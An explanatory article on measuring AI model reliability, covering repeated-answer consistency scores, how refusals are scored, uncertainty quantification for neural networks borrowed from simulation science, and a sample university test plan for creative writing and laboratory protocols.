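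Small differences between models on single tries become large on a stricter measure that counts every answer. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

The best models' errors cluster on particular questions. If the errors had fallen at random, an accuracy of 97% would have produced 16 right answers in a row only about 60% of the time, but the actual figure is higher. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Asking again won't correct those errors, and comparing two answers will expose them only if the model makes a different mistake each time.

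Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable the models are in everyday use. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody tested whether the same people could get all 16 answers right. People answered the original version of each question correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' accuracy on single tries.

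*Humanity's First Exam* counts a refusal as a failure, which makes sense for easy and harmless questions. Counting Opus 5.5's refusals and its few unfinished answers as correct would raise its score on the strict measure from 63.0% to 67.4%. A test about obscure birthdays should score refusals more generously, since declining is often the right response.

Scoring a model by the best of its many attempts is fair only if someone can recognize the best one. A novelist can usually do that for drafts of her own book. If she relied on an automated judge that approves nearly everything, she would do little better than picking a draft at random.

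### Checking a model as scientists check a simulation

Scientists had to decide when to trust computer predictions long before generative models existed. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes the three checks they use. Verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly. Validation tests whether those equations represent the real system well enough for the purpose, usually by comparing predictions with measurements. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much a prediction could change, given what is not known exactly.

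His example is CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London that influenced Britain's lockdown policy in 2020. A team led by Peter Coveney of University College London counted 940 parameters in the program, such as how long an infected person takes to become infectious. The team picked out 60 for closer study and found that 19 of them dominated the predictions. It then ran the simulation thousands of times with different plausible values.

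Highfield reports that the predictions were up to three times as uncertain as the inputs. For one scenario, the runs averaged nearly twice as many deaths as the single run in Imperial's best-known report. Nobody could have learned this from the single run, even by checking its code carefully.

Validation is fairly easy to apply to generative models. Researchers already compare generated videos with recordings of real experiments, and predicted protein structures with measured ones. Verification applies only partly, because a programmer can check that the software runs a network correctly, but no equation defines what the network should reply to a question about a birthday.

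Uncertainty quantification is the hardest of these checks to transfer. An epidemiologist can suggest a plausible range for an infection rate, but no expert can do this for one of a neural network's billion weights, because a single weight has no meaning by itself. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sorts the methods for neural networks into five families. One family, deep ensembles, trains several networks separately and treats their disagreement as uncertainty, which is expensive when training even one network costs millions.

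*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) starts instead from one already trained network. Shifting the network's weights in a few directions raises its error steeply, while shifting them in most other directions makes little difference. The method finds the steepest directions without writing out the full table of curvatures, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. It then makes many copies of the network, each with its weights shifted slightly and at random along those directions. The spread of the copies' predictions gives an interval around the original prediction.

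The variance of the shifts in direction j is

σ_j² = 1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²)

Here λ_j measures how sharply the error curves in that direction, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and β is the weight given to the data. Directions in which the error curves more sharply get smaller shifts, because the data leave less uncertainty about them.

In the standard version of this calculation, β grows with the number of training examples, so the shifts become very small on large datasets. Edeling and Coveney found that the method then needed many more directions to produce wide enough intervals, and that the extra directions distorted the predictions. They avoided this by using the average error per example instead of the total, which keeps β constant.

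On a simple curve with 50 data points, their version needed two directions, compared with 31 for the standard one. They also trained a network with about a million weights to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients. With three directions, their version's 90% intervals contained at least 90% of the measurements held back from training. The standard version's intervals contained only about 60%, even with 50 directions.

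These results are promising but limited. Edeling and Coveney kept adding directions until the intervals covered 90% of the held-back measurements, so that coverage is not an independent test of the method. More evidence alone also doesn't shrink the shifts, because β no longer depends on the number of examples.

They also applied the method to a language model for molecules, but Highfield points out that nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations. A network with a million weights is thousands of times smaller than even a small chatbot. And because a sentence about somebody's career can't have an interval around it the way a predicted strength can, a version for chatbots would need some way to turn differences between sentences into the probability that a claim is true.

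### A test plan for stories and laboratory protocols

Suppose a university wants to use one model in both its creative-writing course and its biology teaching labs, where students would ask it how to carry out experiments.

For the writing course, instructors choose 50 prompts and generate ten drafts for each. They mark the drafts they would want a student to develop, and the score is the share of prompts with at least one such draft. They also record how often the same characters and plots recur across prompts, and whether the drafts contradict themselves. Invented people and places don't lower the score, but a refusal counts as a failure. Someone checks any claims about real people or events that a student would rely on.

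For the laboratories, staff first estimate the harm an error would do. Looking up an incubation temperature takes a student 10 minutes, and using the wrong one ruins eight hours of work, so h/b is 48 and t is 480/490, or about 0.98. For steps that could injure someone, staff don't use a threshold. The model has to quote the approved safety instructions, and it fails if it makes one mistake.

The staff then write 300 questions and check the answers themselves. The laboratory's documents contain no answer to 40 of the questions, so the model should decline those. The staff test the model in two setups: in one it must answer every question, and in the other it receives the documents and the penalty. The results might look like this.

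| Setup | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score with 48 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 250 | 50 | 0 | 83% | −2,150 |
| Documents and penalty | 235 | 2 | 63 | 78% | 139 |

Each point represents 10 minutes. Over 300 questions, the second setup would save students about 23 hours, while the first would waste about 358 hours, even though it is more accurate.

To test consistency, staff ask each of 300 questions in four wordings, four times per wording. A question passes if none of its 16 responses is wrong, and declining to answer does not count as wrong. A model may fail the same question every time, so the 4,800 responses are not independent tests. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a model that fails 1% of all such questions has about a 5% chance of passing 300 chosen at random.

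Evaluators next apply the checks used for simulations. A program verifies units and arithmetic, for example that making 100 milliliters of a 0.5 molar solution from a 5 molar stock takes 10 milliliters of stock. A technician validates 20 complete protocols by carrying them out with harmless samples and comparing the results with those from the laboratory's established methods. The variation among the 16 responses gives a rough measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't reveal errors the model repeats every time.

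Some requests call for both invention and accuracy. Testers ask for a story in which a character prepares a real laboratory solution, then grade the plot as fiction and the preparation steps as a protocol. They also ask a laboratory question right after a story in the same conversation to check whether the model keeps inventing. They repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

The university should keep the two sets of results separate. If the model produces a usable draft for 45 of the 50 prompts but one of its protocols fails when the technician tests it, the writing course can start using the model while the laboratories wait. An average of the two scores would not show the reason for either decision.
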